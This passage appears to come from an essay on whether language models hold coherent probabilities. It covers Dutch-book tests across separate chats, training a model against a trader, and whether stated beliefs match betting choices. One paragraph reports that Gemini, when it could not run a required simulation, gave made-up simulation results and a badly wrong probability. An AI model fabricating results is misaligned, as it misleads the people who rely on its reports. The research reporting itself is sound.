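Some of Gemini's answers, each from a separate chat, were:

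| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Sure loss on $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the US presidency in 2028? | 50% | Will someone who isn't a Democrat win? | 55% | 5 cents |
| Will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it hold at least 75%? | 80% | At least 20 cents |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 7 cents |

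When each question had its own chat, nearly every model failed more than half the scenarios on nearly every test. When related questions came in the same chat, Gemini failed one in ten of all scenarios and Gemma failed one in thirty. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that persists from one chat to the next.

These failure rates need careful interpretation because any discrepancy counts as a failure, however small, and the tests with six events give a model many chances to fail. The settings also allowed some randomness, so a model might have given different answers to the same question. Some pairs of descriptions don't quite match. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and a share price can dip below $100 during the day but close above it.

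In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of the discrepancies. They showed 15 models a share's returns over the previous 60 days and asked about each of 14 possible results for the next day in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bookie could guarantee, counting each $1 ticket bought or sold as a $1 stake.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. If the model traded bets that pay $1 at these probabilities, a bookie could buy from it the bets on the two separate ranges and sell it the bet on the combined range, for a certain profit of 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per bet. The profit per bet also measures how incoherent the probabilities are, because changing each one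 by about 0.011 would make them consistent.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was due to chance, since 95 per cent of its answers were the same in all five attempts.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its guaranteed losses rose when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Some remarks increased the losses about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once reduced the losses almost to zero, consistent with the single-chat results of Filbry and colleagues.

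### Can training remove the incoherence?

Dragonevskiy argues that larger models won't necessarily solve the problem, because language models learn to imitate texts whose authors disagree. Suppose half the texts about some claim come from an author who asserts it and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. A perfect imitator will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it isn't. A bookie can ask informally and buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, then ask formally and sell it back for 60 cents, for a certain profit of 20 cents.

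In the training texts, style is evidence about which author is writing, so responding to style helps the model imitate them. But the same habit makes the model's advice inconsistent, because a user's choice of style has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy's experiments on small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) only partly fit this argument. Within a single question format, the planned measure of incoherence was close to zero. A later analysis found larger gaps between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, with average guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Some of the apparent coherence was of little value, because the largest model was nearly certain of almost everything, and probabilities of 0 and 1 can be coherent even when they are wrong.

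Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model against a trader, adding the trader's guaranteed profit to the model's penalty. In half the runs, the model became coherent by no longer tracking the truth, in some cases by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts mostly prevented this. With that reward, the profit from differences between formats fell to about a third of its level under ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. Results with the largest model were less reliable, and one of its four runs still collapsed.

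### Updating with too little computation

Limited computing power also affects how a model changes its probabilities, because exact conditionalization is often too expensive. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much a bookie can take from a model that only approximates it. They compare its current probabilities with the average of those it expects to have after seeing more data. If the distance between them is D, the largest share of the model's wealth that a bookie can be sure of taking is

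D ÷ (1 + D)

For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.4 today, but expects its later forecasts to average 0.5, is open to a sure loss of about 9 per cent of its wealth. The barometer agent would pass this test, because its credence in rain never changed and the test doesn't cover conditional credences.

In the experiments, incoherent models often chose different data to collect depending on which of several normally equivalent formulas they used. The resulting loss depended mainly on how accurate the models' predictions were, not on how incoherent the models were.

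More computation can help a lot. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemma to identify a fictional protein from a measurement. Gemma gave the most likely candidate a probability of 0.643 when it answered immediately, and the correct 0.967 when it could reason first. A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. When Gemini couldn't run one, it reported made-up results and gave 0.847 to a protein whose probability was about 0.26. When it could run code, it gave 0.266.

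Gemini's made-up probabilities summed to 1, so a bookie couldn't have made a Dutch book against it. But someone who had run the simulation could have sold it a $1 ticket on that protein for 80 cents, and Gemini would have lost about 54 cents on average.

### From answers to bets

Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade at the prices in their tests, so the profits measure incoherence rather than money lost. The probability a model states also need not be the price at which it would bet. Hedden showed the same for agents in general when objecting to the Dutch book argument.

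*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a clinical decision. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities did not, although the difference was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test something closer to betting. They presented models with the same choice in several forms, including a bet at 2 to 1, an instruction to act if the probability exceeded one third, and a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected utility would treat them all alike. The most capable models were much less likely to give incompatible answers, such as calling an event 60 per cent likely but refusing a bet on it at 2 to 1. However, the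 experiment did not measure what the models would win or lose.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of Llama 3.1 8B receive the prices in a simulated market and choose an outcome to bet on. But each prompt concerns a single question with two possible answers, and the hostile traders are instructed to bet against the truth, not to look for related questions that the model prices inconsistently.

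None of these experiments shows a model accepting and paying for every bet in a Dutch book. The single-conversation results suggest that a bookie would do better to offer each bet in a different conversation. If one company's account paid for all the bets, the conversations would be like Christensen's two people who disagree. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their probabilities across conversations. This record would also let a model check a new price against those it had already offered.
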